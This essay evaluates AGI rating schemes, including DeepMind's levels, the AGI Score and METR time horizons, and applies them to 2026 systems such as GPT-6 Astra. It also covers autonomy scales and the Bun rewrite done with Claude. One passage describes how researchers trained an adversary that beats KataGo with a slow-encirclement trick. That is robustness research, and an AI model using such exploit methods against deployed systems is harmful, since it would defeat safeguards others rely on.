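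For a rare skill, such as reading circuit diagrams, the new standard is far easier to meet than the skilled-adult rule. Scoring by faculty widens this gap, because each person gets one score for the whole faculty. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* puts specialist knowledge under memory and gives eight examples, including law, medicine and coding. Suppose a test covers those eight fields, and each participant scores 80 in their own field and 20 in the other seven, for an average of 27.5. A system that scores 40 in every field has a higher average than every participant, yet the specialists in each field score twice as high. On the 2023 scale, the system would be Emerging in all eight.

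The effect would be smaller in practice, because real people know about more than one thing and memory covers much more than specialist facts. But it still favours any system that knows a little about everything, as language models do. A system could reach the 99th percentile on all ten faculties without being an Exceptional AGI, or perhaps even a Competent one.

In another respect, the profile is more demanding than the levels. A system must do well on all ten faculties to match people across the board, but it can reach a level by doing well on most tasks.

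Burnell and his co-authors do not assign a level to any system, real or hypothetical, or explain how to convert a profile into a level. The conversion would require knowing how each faculty affects performance on real tasks, which they acknowledge researchers still have to establish.

### The competition to build the missing tests

The profile requires tests that do not yet exist. When Google DeepMind announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, it also launched a competition on Kaggle, Google's data-science contest platform, to build tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes totalled $200,000, including four grand prizes of $25,000. Submissions closed on 16 April 2026, and the results were due on 1 June.

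GAUGE, a test of metacognition, won one of the grand prizes, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer, Eros Innovation. GAUGE checks whether a model declines to give an answer it is unsure of. Its two developers tested eight models with questions on mathematics, logic and facts.

This is close to the 2023 requirement that a system should know when to ask for help. Calibration alone doesn't measure this, because a model can accurately report low confidence and still answer. Eros Innovation gives no scores for the eight models and mentions no human participants. Without a human sample, GAUGE can compare models but can't place them on a cognitive profile.

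### The AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues, including Gary Marcus, do produce a single score. They define AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. They base their test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from over a century of statistical work on test results. The test divides intelligence into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI.

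| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **AGI Score** | **27%** | **57%** |

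Each ability is divided into narrower parts, each worth a fixed number of points. In visual processing, for example, perception is worth 4 points, generating images and video 3, visual reasoning 2 and scanning a complex picture 1. A third of GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the questions, because graders can reword them or write new ones. Two graders may also give the same system different scores, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

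GPT-5's score of 57% means that it earned 57 of the 100 points available for abilities that well-educated people often have. The score isn't a percentile, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 outperforms 57% of those people. Full marks require mastery of every area in the test, so plenty of people with degrees would presumably score below 100% too.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* cites the AGI Score among existing efforts that do not cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. The AGI Score has no separate category for metacognition, for instance, although it includes theory of mind under reasoning. Its closest test of whether a system knows its limits is the check for made-up facts, under memory retrieval.

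### Whether abilities can be added up

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their total score can mislead. A system with full marks on everything except long-term memory storage would score 90%, yet it would have a kind of amnesia and be severely limited. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total and accept that other weights would be reasonable.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that giving all ten abilities equal weight is itself a strong claim that they matter equally. A slow system can still learn and reason if it has enough time, but a system that retains nothing can't build on experience. He sees general intelligence as a cluster of abilities plus the mechanisms that keep them working together when conditions change, and a checklist records only the abilities.

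He proposes weighting each ability by how central it is. The weights come mostly from studies of how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, adjusted somewhat for which abilities depend on which. In his example, reasoning counts for 14%, knowledge and mathematics for 13% each, working memory for 12%, reading and writing together for 12%, vision and hearing for 8% each, memory storage and memory retrieval for 7% each, and speed for 6%.

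These weights don't solve the problem he starts from. They lower the weight of memory storage from 10% to 7%, so a system that can't store anything loses fewer points. Applied to the scores above, they raise GPT-5 from 57% to about 64% and GPT-4 from 27% to about 30%. Part of the reason is that Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treats storage and retrieval as one ability, which Hendrycks and colleagues split in two and so count twice. Another is that the weights favour knowledge, mathematics and reading, which are GPT-5's strengths.

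Reynolds presents the weights as a provisional starting point and acknowledges that they rest on correlations among people, not on experiments that show which abilities depend on which. There is good reason to doubt that the human pattern carries over to AI, because GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, which would be extraordinary in a person.

He also objects, more convincingly, that a single test can't distinguish a lasting ability from one that disappears when the session ends. He would retest systems after 24 hours, 72 hours and a week, in new sessions that carry nothing over, and measure whether the pattern of strengths and weaknesses stays the same, whether the system still knows what testers taught it, and whether it makes fewer mistakes after feedback.

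Reynolds combines these three measures with a geometric mean. A system that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets about 0.54, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.67. He doesn't apply the same rule to the ten abilities, though it would address his complaint about memory more directly than new weights do. It would also be very harsh, since GPT-5's zero for storage would make its overall score zero.

Reynolds also disagrees with Google DeepMind about tools. He separates aids that extend an ability from aids that stand in for a missing one, and would test a system with its aids intact, then damaged, then removed. In one invented example, two systems both score 80% at retrieving information. Without their aids, one drops to 65% and the other to 20%. He would base the rating on the results with few or no aids, whereas *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing the system with all its built-in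 parts.

The whole-system test seems right for predicting what a product will do for its users, who will also have the tools. But anyone who relies on the product also needs to know what happens when a tool breaks, and only Reynolds's procedure would show that. Examiners could report both results.

Burnell and his co-authors do not assign any system a Level of AGI, and neither do Reynolds or Hendrycks and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the levels only in a list of related work. A perfect AGI Score would be good evidence of Competent performance at common skills such as reading and arithmetic. It would not establish a system's level, though, because the test deliberately leaves out specialised professional know-how and so would not show how the system compares with practising lawyers or translators.

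## Where the paper placed real systems, and where today's would go

Without an official test, Morris and colleagues rated real systems by judgement. Their matrix contains these examples:

| Level | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | Jigsaw's toxicity detectors; Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant; PaLI; Watson; the best language models on some tasks | Not yet achieved |
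| 3, Expert | Grammarly, Imagen, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4, Exceptional | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5, Superhuman | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Not yet achieved (ASI) |

SHRDLU, from 1971, moved blocks around a simulated table in response to typed instructions. PaLI answers questions about pictures, Imagen and DALL-E 2 turn written descriptions into images, and Deep Blue and Stockfish play chess.

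Morris and colleagues warn in the caption that the placements are approximate and that an unambiguous classification needs a standard set of test tasks. In an earlier version, they said they based the placements on published descriptions of the systems and experience of using them. Several entries look doubtful when checked against the definitions.

### Mechanical Turk, Siri and Watson

Amazon Mechanical Turk counts as general because its workers can take on almost any task that fits on a screen, and as non-AI because they are human. This puts it one level below ChatGPT, which in 2023 did worse than a skilled person at most tasks. Calculator software is also Level 0, even though it beats everyone at arithmetic. These placements are possible because Level 0 records only the absence of AI, while Levels 1 to 5 rank performance. Mechanical Turk could also stop being Level 0 without anyone noticing,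 if its workers paste their jobs into a chatbot.

Siri's Competent rating depends on how the examiner describes the task. Nearly every adult can set a timer and so belongs to the comparison group for that task. The median adult almost never gets it wrong, so an assistant that mishears one request in twenty performs below the median. But if the task is to answer any short spoken question within a second, about, say, the weather in Lisbon or the length of a song, few people could match Siri without a device of their own.

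Watson is hard to place because the name covers two things. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat two of the most successful champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, so Competent is surely too low for that system at quiz questions. IBM later sold business software under the same name, and Morris and colleagues cite its product page. Competent may suit that software.

### DALL-E 2 and AlphaFold

DALL-E 2's Expert rating is based on a comparison with people in general, and it would rate lower against illustrators. Morris and colleagues write that hands with the wrong number of fingers and illegible lettering keep the program out of Exceptional. A median illustrator doesn't make those mistakes, so they should also keep it out of Competent for pictures that include hands or lettering. Expert might be fair for pictures with neither, such as a misty landscape.

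"Levels of AGI" cites user studies and PromptBase, a website where skilled users sell prompts, as evidence that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in ordinary use. People would have little reason to buy prompts if they could get equally good pictures from their own.

AlphaFold's Superhuman rating rests on a comparison with the world's top scientists at predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. But nobody does this task unaided. Biologists either determine the structure in a laboratory, with X-rays or electron microscopes, or run a prediction program. Much weaker software would also be Superhuman if the comparison were with a scientist using pencil and paper. If the comparison were with laboratory methods, AlphaFold couldn't win on accuracy, because researchers score its predictions against laboratory structures.

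The rating makes most sense as a comparison with teams of scientists who use their own prediction software. AlphaFold 2 beat such teams in a blind competition in 2020. Its other great advantage is the number of structures it predicts, which the tiers do not measure. Its database has grown to more than 200 million predicted structures, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026).

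### Go programs and "100% of humans"

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one in 2016. The lost game is a reason to rate it Exceptional rather than Superhuman. But Morris and colleagues cite two papers for their AlphaGo entry, and the second, from 2017, describes AlphaGo Zero. That program learned entirely by playing against itself and beat the 2016 program by 100 games to none. AlphaZero, which applied the same method to Go, chess and shogi, is rated one tier higher. If the AlphaGo entry is meant to include AlphaGo Zero, that program's rating is too low.

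AlphaZero's rating rests on the indirect argument that it beat the strongest programs and those programs beat the strongest people. Research on KataGo, a similar open-source Go program that plays far better than any professional, shows how such an argument can fail. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Ordinary amateurs could beat this second program. It won against KataGo by slowly encircling a large group of stones, a danger that KataGo misjudged until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

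KataGo "outperforms 100% of humans" in ordinary games, but not if the phrase covers every person playing however they like, because Pelrine beats it. Percentiles assume that players can be ranked in a single order from best to worst. That isn't possible here, because KataGo beats the top professionals, the top professionals beat Pelrine, and Pelrine beats KataGo.

Any Superhuman rating should come with a note on whether the human opponents had time to study the system and look for weaknesses. Before anyone knew the trick, a thousand wins against professionals would have looked like proof that the system was superhuman. Such a weakness would matter much more in a system that screens payments for fraud, because criminals have a strong reason to look for one.

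### Self-driving cars

In the earlier version, Morris and colleagues expected a car at SAE Level 5 (full automation) to be Superhuman Narrow AI. They conceded in a footnote that Exceptional was arguable, but suggested that the public might not accept such cars as safe unless they were Superhuman. The later version drops the footnote and puts the car's expected performance at Level 4 or 5. This is an improvement, since public acceptance doesn't show how well a car drives.

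Even the wider estimate doesn't follow from the SAE level, because a car that drove itself everywhere as well as the median driver would be only Competent. Crash statistics would be better evidence. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) lists Waymo's crash comparisons for its driverless taxis among the established benchmarks outside text. Such comparisons can show that a fleet is safer than the average driver. But serious crashes are so rare that an individual driver's record is mostly luck, so nobody can identify the drivers at the 99th percentile.

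### Why the chatbots of 2023 were Emerging

Morris and colleagues rated the language models of September 2023 as only Emerging at tasks that depend on getting facts right, as well as at mathematics. The chatbots of 2023 could answer far more questions than any untrained person, but they also invented answers and presented them as confidently as true ones. A professional fact-checker may know less and still be much better at these tasks.

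The models reached Competent on short essays and simple code, but their overall rating stayed at Emerging because they were still Emerging on most tasks. Morris and colleagues wrote that the rating would rise once performance improved "for a broader set of tasks". A system therefore reaches Competent AGI by getting reasonably good at many things, and an outstanding result in one field counts no more toward that rating than a competent one.

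### Test scores in late 2026

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published new placements since then, so anyone placing the systems of late 2026 has to use benchmarks designed for other purposes. The best documented of these systems is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026. The scores below come from AGI Society and from Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. OpenAI reported most of them itself.

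| Test | What it covers | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | Working out unfamiliar games | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Working out unfamiliar games | 62.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a text command line | 57.9% |
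| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Very hard academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Workflows with many steps | 41.4% |

Mathematics, one of the weak areas in 2023, has changed the most. The FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, written for the research institute Epoch AI, span so many specialised branches of mathematics that few if any mathematicians could solve most of them. On these problems, a rating of Exceptional or even Superhuman looks right for today's systems. But each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check, and the test does not cover deciding which problems are worth working on, which mathematicians also have to do.

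OpenAI has since announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The framework rates each system separately, so this cannot count towards Astra's rating. As AGI Society points out, OpenAI credits the proof to a stronger internal model and says Astra only helped to formalise and verify it.

ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the framework's requirement that a general system learn new skills. ARC Prize, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, puts a system in a small game without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of the games. Astra has two scores because it was tested with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. Business Standard explains that the standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after each move, so that models from different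 companies compete on equal terms, while the other harness, an adapter, lets Astra keep its reasoning.

The higher score is the better one for rating Astra against people, provided that Astra's ordinary users get the same memory. People remember what they were thinking one move ago, and a harness that makes a model forget puts it at a disadvantage that has nothing to do with other companies' models. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the game levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average, but also that independent researchers complain that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation.

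Astra is therefore probably above the 50th percentile at solving this kind of puzzle. Solving such puzzles is still very different from learning a job over several months. ARC Prize does not treat a near-perfect score as proof of AGI, because its games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

The other scores are harder to convert into levels because they are success rates, while the levels are defined by percentiles. Astra completes 59.3% of the office tasks in Agents' Last Exam. That would make it Competent at office work if the median office worker completes 50% of them, but not if the median is 80%.

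### Time horizons and their limits

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. It gives models a large set of tasks that people have also done and measures each task's length by the time people needed. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability, usually 50% and sometimes 80%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they add in the full title that the capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

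Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon has reached about one working week for recent models, including Astra, and doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows about tenfold a year.

A model with a week-long horizon can't necessarily replace a worker for a week. At the 50% threshold, it fails half of the tasks of that length. Even an 80% success rate is low when tasks depend on one another. If a job consists of five such tasks in a row, with independent failures and nobody to correct them, the whole job succeeds about a third of the time (0.8 to the power of 5). People fail long tasks too, so these failures alone don't put a model below the median professional. To find out whether it is below, METR would have to compare the success rates of models and professionals on the same tasks, whereas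 a horizon relates a model's success rate to the time people take.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the horizons also exaggerate what models can do at work. He compares them with OpenAI's figures for its own staff's research tasks. METR's trend of doubling every 3.6 months implies that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success should have slightly more than doubled between June and October 2026, but it grew far more slowly. Naam explains the gap by saying that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. His evidence comes mainly from OpenAI and Google, and he notes that Anthropic has not released data of the same quality. Faisal reports that OpenAI acknowledges a similar gap.

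METR has started to test models on untidy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The second result is more informative for a rating because it includes a human comparison. For the first, it would help to know how many human-designed evaluations the same staff would have found useful.

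The cause is probably how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever succeeded, which requires a quick and clear measure of success. Code passes or fails its tests, but it may take years to learn whether a new research direction was a good idea.

Research inside AI companies follows a similar pattern. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI use, though this figure was very uncertain. But Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants, and that fully autonomous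 contributions were still rare but likely to become more common soon.

This is only indirect evidence about ability, since a company might keep people in charge of a system that could work without them. METR's conclusions are also hard to check, because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said when Astra launched, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Business Standard notes that OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials, and Brockman left it to users to decide, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, declared in a post that AGI had arrived. The post also promoted the Nvidia hardware on which OpenAI trained Astra.

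Neither man defined AGI. If Brockman meant the definition in OpenAI's charter, his claim was a strong one, because Morris and colleagues match that definition to Exceptional AGI, which requires performance at or above the 99th percentile on most tasks. Astra's score of 41.4% on AutomationBench makes that level implausible.

Marcus, who attached five trials to his definition of AGI in 2022, rejected the claims. His *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), published the day the model came out, called it a genuine advance. He welcomed the way it built explicit symbolic models of the games in ARC-AGI-3, an approach he had long recommended, but he wanted to know how robust this ability was. He expected the model to do best where answers could be checked and to struggle with open-ended tasks. METR's results in November fit that prediction well.

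Marcus later wrote that declaring AGI without defining it muddied the debate, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports. He estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Meeting eight would be strong evidence of generality. The criteria are not a good test of Competent AGI, because three of them require books, screenplays and scientific discoveries good enough to win the top prizes in their fields, which the median professional never manages. Astra could therefore be Competent even if Marcus's estimate is right.

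Demis Hassabis, who became chair of Google DeepMind in 2026, also thinks that AGI lies ahead. Observer (2026) reported that in February he described current systems as having "jagged intelligence". One of Google DeepMind's models had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet such models still made elementary mistakes. He also said that they stop learning after release and plan poorly over long periods. He put AGI five to eight years away.

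By October he had shortened this to two or three years, a change that Tom's Guide links to the progress of AI agents in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Google DeepMind's public position in September was also that AGI is close, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026).

Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean something much harder to achieve than Competent AGI. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that he requires the full range of human cognitive abilities and proposes an "Einstein Test", in which a system that knows only the science of 1911 has to come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In Exame's account, the system starts from the knowledge of 1901 and has to match Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Nearly every physicist who has ever lived would fail either version. So when he says AGI is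 two or three years away, he isn't denying that a Competent AGI might already exist.

### The level that the evidence allows

Astra is clearly at least an Emerging AGI. It can do many more kinds of tasks than the chatbots of 2023, and in mathematics and programming it is well beyond Competent. It is unclear whether it matches the median skilled adult on *most* cognitive tasks.

Astra probably performs at the Competent level on short, well-specified tasks with checkable answers. If a benchmark contained only such tasks and required success on a simple majority, Astra would very likely count as a Competent AGI. But Morris and colleagues want realistic tasks, including open-ended ones, and expect the share a model must pass to be very high. Astra's poor results on judgement could then hold it back, and the doubts about its long-term learning would also count against it. Emerging AGI is therefore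 the highest level that the published evidence establishes. Competent AGI is plausible but unproven, and Expert AGI is hard to defend.

This puts Astra in the Emerging tier with the ChatGPT of 2023, because the tier is wide enough to include both even though they differ greatly in ability.

Brockman and Marcus can both cite real results, and a firmer verdict is not yet possible, mostly because data on human performance is missing. OpenAI published success rates for Astra, but assigning a level requires the results of skilled adults on the same tasks. Someone would also have to settle the list of tasks and decide whether a system can fail the learning tasks and still pass overall.

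The most capable systems may not be open to outside testing. Morris and colleagues marked Competent AGI "not yet achieved" only for *public* systems. Live Science reports that OpenAI has since abandoned the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Because the levels depend on a system's potential rather than its deployment, an unreleased model could be the first Competent AGI, and only its developer would have the evidence.

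## The six levels of autonomy, from tool to agent

A capability rating doesn't determine how much work people hand over to an AI system. A law firm could use the same language model to check the spelling in a contract, or to draft the contract, negotiate it and send it for signature. Morris and colleagues describe these choices with their autonomy scale, and name the capability levels at which they expect each level of autonomy to become possible or likely.

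| Autonomy level | Division of work | Examples | Possible with | Likely with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | The person does everything | Sketching in pencil; typing in a text editor | No AI needed | No AI needed |
| 1, AI as a Tool | The person fully controls the task and automates mundane parts of it | Using a search engine or grammar checker; reading a sign with a translation app | Emerging Narrow AI | Competent Narrow AI |
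| 2, AI as a Consultant | The AI has a substantive role, but only when a person invokes it | Summarising documents; generating code; getting most of one's entertainment from a recommender system | Competent Narrow AI | Expert Narrow AI; Emerging AGI |
| 3, AI as a Collaborator | Person and AI are equals who coordinate goals and tasks | Training against a chess program; socialising with AI-generated personalities | Emerging AGI | Expert Narrow AI; Competent AGI |
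| 4, AI as an Expert | The AI drives the interaction, and the person gives guidance and feedback or does sub-tasks | Advancing science with AI, as in protein folding | Exceptional Narrow AI | Expert AGI |
| 5, AI as an Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistants ("not yet unlocked") | None given | Exceptional AGI; ASI |

"Possible" and "likely" refer to people successfully deploying and adopting a way of working, so the last two columns are partly forecasts about society. "AI as an Expert", a way of working, is easy to confuse with "Expert AGI", a capability level that makes it likely.

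### Capability unlocks, people choose

Levels of AGI bases its table on the claim that capability "unlocks" ways of working. It would be unwise to let a program that misreads every third letter of complaint settle complaints by itself, though it might still be useful for sorting the post. As systems improve, more of the levels become practical.

Designers and users may choose a lower level of autonomy than the system's capabilities allow, after weighing safety and other considerations. The designers of an e-mail assistant, for example, might make it ask before it sends each message, even if it could manage the whole inbox alone.

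The highest available level of autonomy may also be the wrong one. For example, Morris and colleagues argue that even when fully self-driving cars are common, people will have reasons to use a car with no automation, such as teaching a learner, holding a driving test, enjoying the drive, or continuing when the sensors fail in extreme weather.

Unlike OpenAI's charter, this framework does not require an AGI to be autonomous. An organisation could build an AGI and never let it act alone, or let it act alone in some settings and only on request in others.

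The argument is sound as a claim about what people can do, but weaker as a prediction because it assumes that they get to choose. Users may not know which level they have been given. *Defining AI Agents* describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to type a request because they didn't know how far the agent would go.

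Companies have the opposite problem. They know what they are giving up, but every check they keep slows them down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as its model, Claude, generates more of the code. A company in that position can speed up by reviewing less, and so can its competitors.

### Why narrow systems need higher performance

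The table mostly requires higher performance from narrow systems than from general ones for the same level of autonomy. AI as a Consultant, for example, becomes likely with Expert Narrow AI or with Emerging AGI, which is two performance tiers lower. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the uneven abilities of general systems. An Emerging AGI may be Competent or even Expert at some tasks, and people can give it a larger role in those.

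Suppose a general model is Emerging overall but Expert at summarising reports. An office can consult it about reports and not use it for the accounts. A narrow summarising program that is only Emerging has no stronger skill for the office to use.

Both systems need the same level of performance on the task itself. The general model's second rating, as Expert Narrow AI for summarising, justifies the larger role. The overall rating shows only that the model is probably good enough at something. To decide what to delegate, the office needs ratings for individual tasks, which is a practical reason for the model cards that Morris and colleagues recommend.

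Generality matters more directly at the upper levels. Morris and colleagues write that AI may only work well as a Collaborator, Expert or Agent if it also has metacognitive abilities, such as knowing when to ask for help and working out what a person is thinking. Narrow systems usually lack these abilities, which would explain why none appears in the row for agents. But this doesn't fit well with the chess program in the row for collaborators, because a chess program can be an excellent training partner without working out what the player is trying to learn.

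### Older scales of automation

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. At the lowest level the computer offers no help, and at the highest it decides everything and ignores the human. The levels in between include suggesting one course of action, acting if the person approves, allowing the person a limited time to veto, and acting first and reporting afterwards.

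Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined this in 2000 by separating four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A machine can have high automation in one function and low automation in another.

Morris and colleagues call these older scales computer-centric, because they measure how much control the designer gives the computer. Their own scale describes styles of interaction, and they connect it to capability and risk. The contrast seems overstated, because approving and vetoing are interactions too, and a scale that runs from "human does everything" to "fully autonomous AI" also measures control.

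"Levels of AGI" cites the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's observation that automation is not a zero-sum game, and presents it as compatible with the paper's own view. A camera, for example, can set the focus and exposure while the photographer stays in full control of the picture. But a single scale of six levels can't easily represent high automation combined with high human control, since each step up gives the machine a larger role and the person a smaller one.

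Unlike Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the DeepMind scale considers whether the AI helps to set the goals. At the Collaborator level, person and machine work out together what they are trying to do. But it has less detail at the top, with only two levels to cover an AI that waits for approval, one that allows ten seconds for a veto and one that reports afterwards, which are very different for the user.

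Some researchers have returned to the finer approach. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) separates the authority to carry out a task from the authority to break it into parts, to start it, and to change the rules of the collaboration. It relates its five levels to ranges on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

### Two examples that fit badly

Morris and colleagues classify a recommender system as a consultant, which has a substantive role "only when invoked by a human". That label fits when someone searches a film service for a thriller and picks from five suggestions. It is much less convincing when someone opens a video app and watches whatever plays next for two hours. That person invokes the system once, and it then chooses every video, using each skip or like as feedback. This matches the description of AI as an Expert, in which the AI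 drives the interaction.

Both people could be using the same recommender, and the difference lies in the interface. This supports the framework's claim that design determines the autonomy level, but it also means that "a recommender system" is too broad a category to have a single level.

The protein example has the reverse problem. A biologist decides which protein AlphaFold should analyse, judges whether the prediction is plausible and plans the next experiment. AlphaFold does not drive that interaction, so it fits the description of a Consultant. A better example of AI as an Expert would be a system that chose the proteins, proposed the experiments and asked laboratory staff to run them.

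*Levels of AGI* may have placed AlphaFold two levels too high because the system outperforms every scientist at its task. If so, the placement confuses capability with autonomy, which the scale is meant to separate. Parasuraman's four functions make it easier to classify both AlphaFold and an autoplaying video feed. AlphaFold automates nearly all of one kind of analysis but none of the decisions, while the video feed automates deciding and acting as well.

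### Whether agents arrived early

In the row for agents, "Levels of AGI" forecasts that fully autonomous AI becomes likely with Exceptional AGI or ASI. Companies have been selling AI agents since at least 2025, although the published evidence doesn't show that any system has reached even Competent AGI.

Some simple systems already work without supervision, such as spam filters, which sort mail without anyone approving each decision. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) point out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that a not very capable agent can act autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks. Morris and colleagues probably had general assistants in mind, but their description of the level, "fully autonomous AI", doesn't exclude narrow systems. They estimate that a fully self-driving car would be a narrow system.

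For general systems, one of the best-documented cases is the rewriting of Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude translated Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors that had repeatedly caused problems in Bun. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral source.

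The original had 535,496 lines of code, and the translation took 11 days in May 2026. Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows. In a typical one, a copy of Claude wrote or repaired some code, two more copies looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 copies worked at once. Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year.

The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks on each of the three platforms he gives figures for. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) later found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. On this evidence, the way of working succeeded, which is a requirement for "unlocking".

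Sumner still guided the work, so it was not fully autonomous. He spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude, tested the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448, and read the workflows' output on most of the 11 days. When he found a recurring fault, he had Claude change the workflow that caused it. He also decided when the result was good enough to merge into the main version of the program. This is AI as an Expert, the level at which the AI does most of the work and a person gives guidance and feedback.

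The answer depends on the size of the task, which Morris and colleagues don't specify. Copies of Claude could translate, review and correct a single file without human involvement, so for that file the system was an agent. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* distinguishes four kinds of authority, which make the division between Claude and Sumner clearer. Claude carried out the tasks and did much of the work of breaking them down, while Sumner kept the authority to start the project and to change how the copies worked together.

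The Bun translation is consistent with the table, in which AI as an Expert becomes possible with Exceptional Narrow AI. A general model can meet that requirement through its strongest skill, and current models do best at checkable tasks such as translating code that already has thorough tests.

Anthropic's data on its own research suggests this arrangement is becoming common. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index Anthropic published in September 2026 that rates its AI research and development on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale resembles DeepMind's and runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

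Claude worked at AL4 on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5, where a system would identify a problem and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

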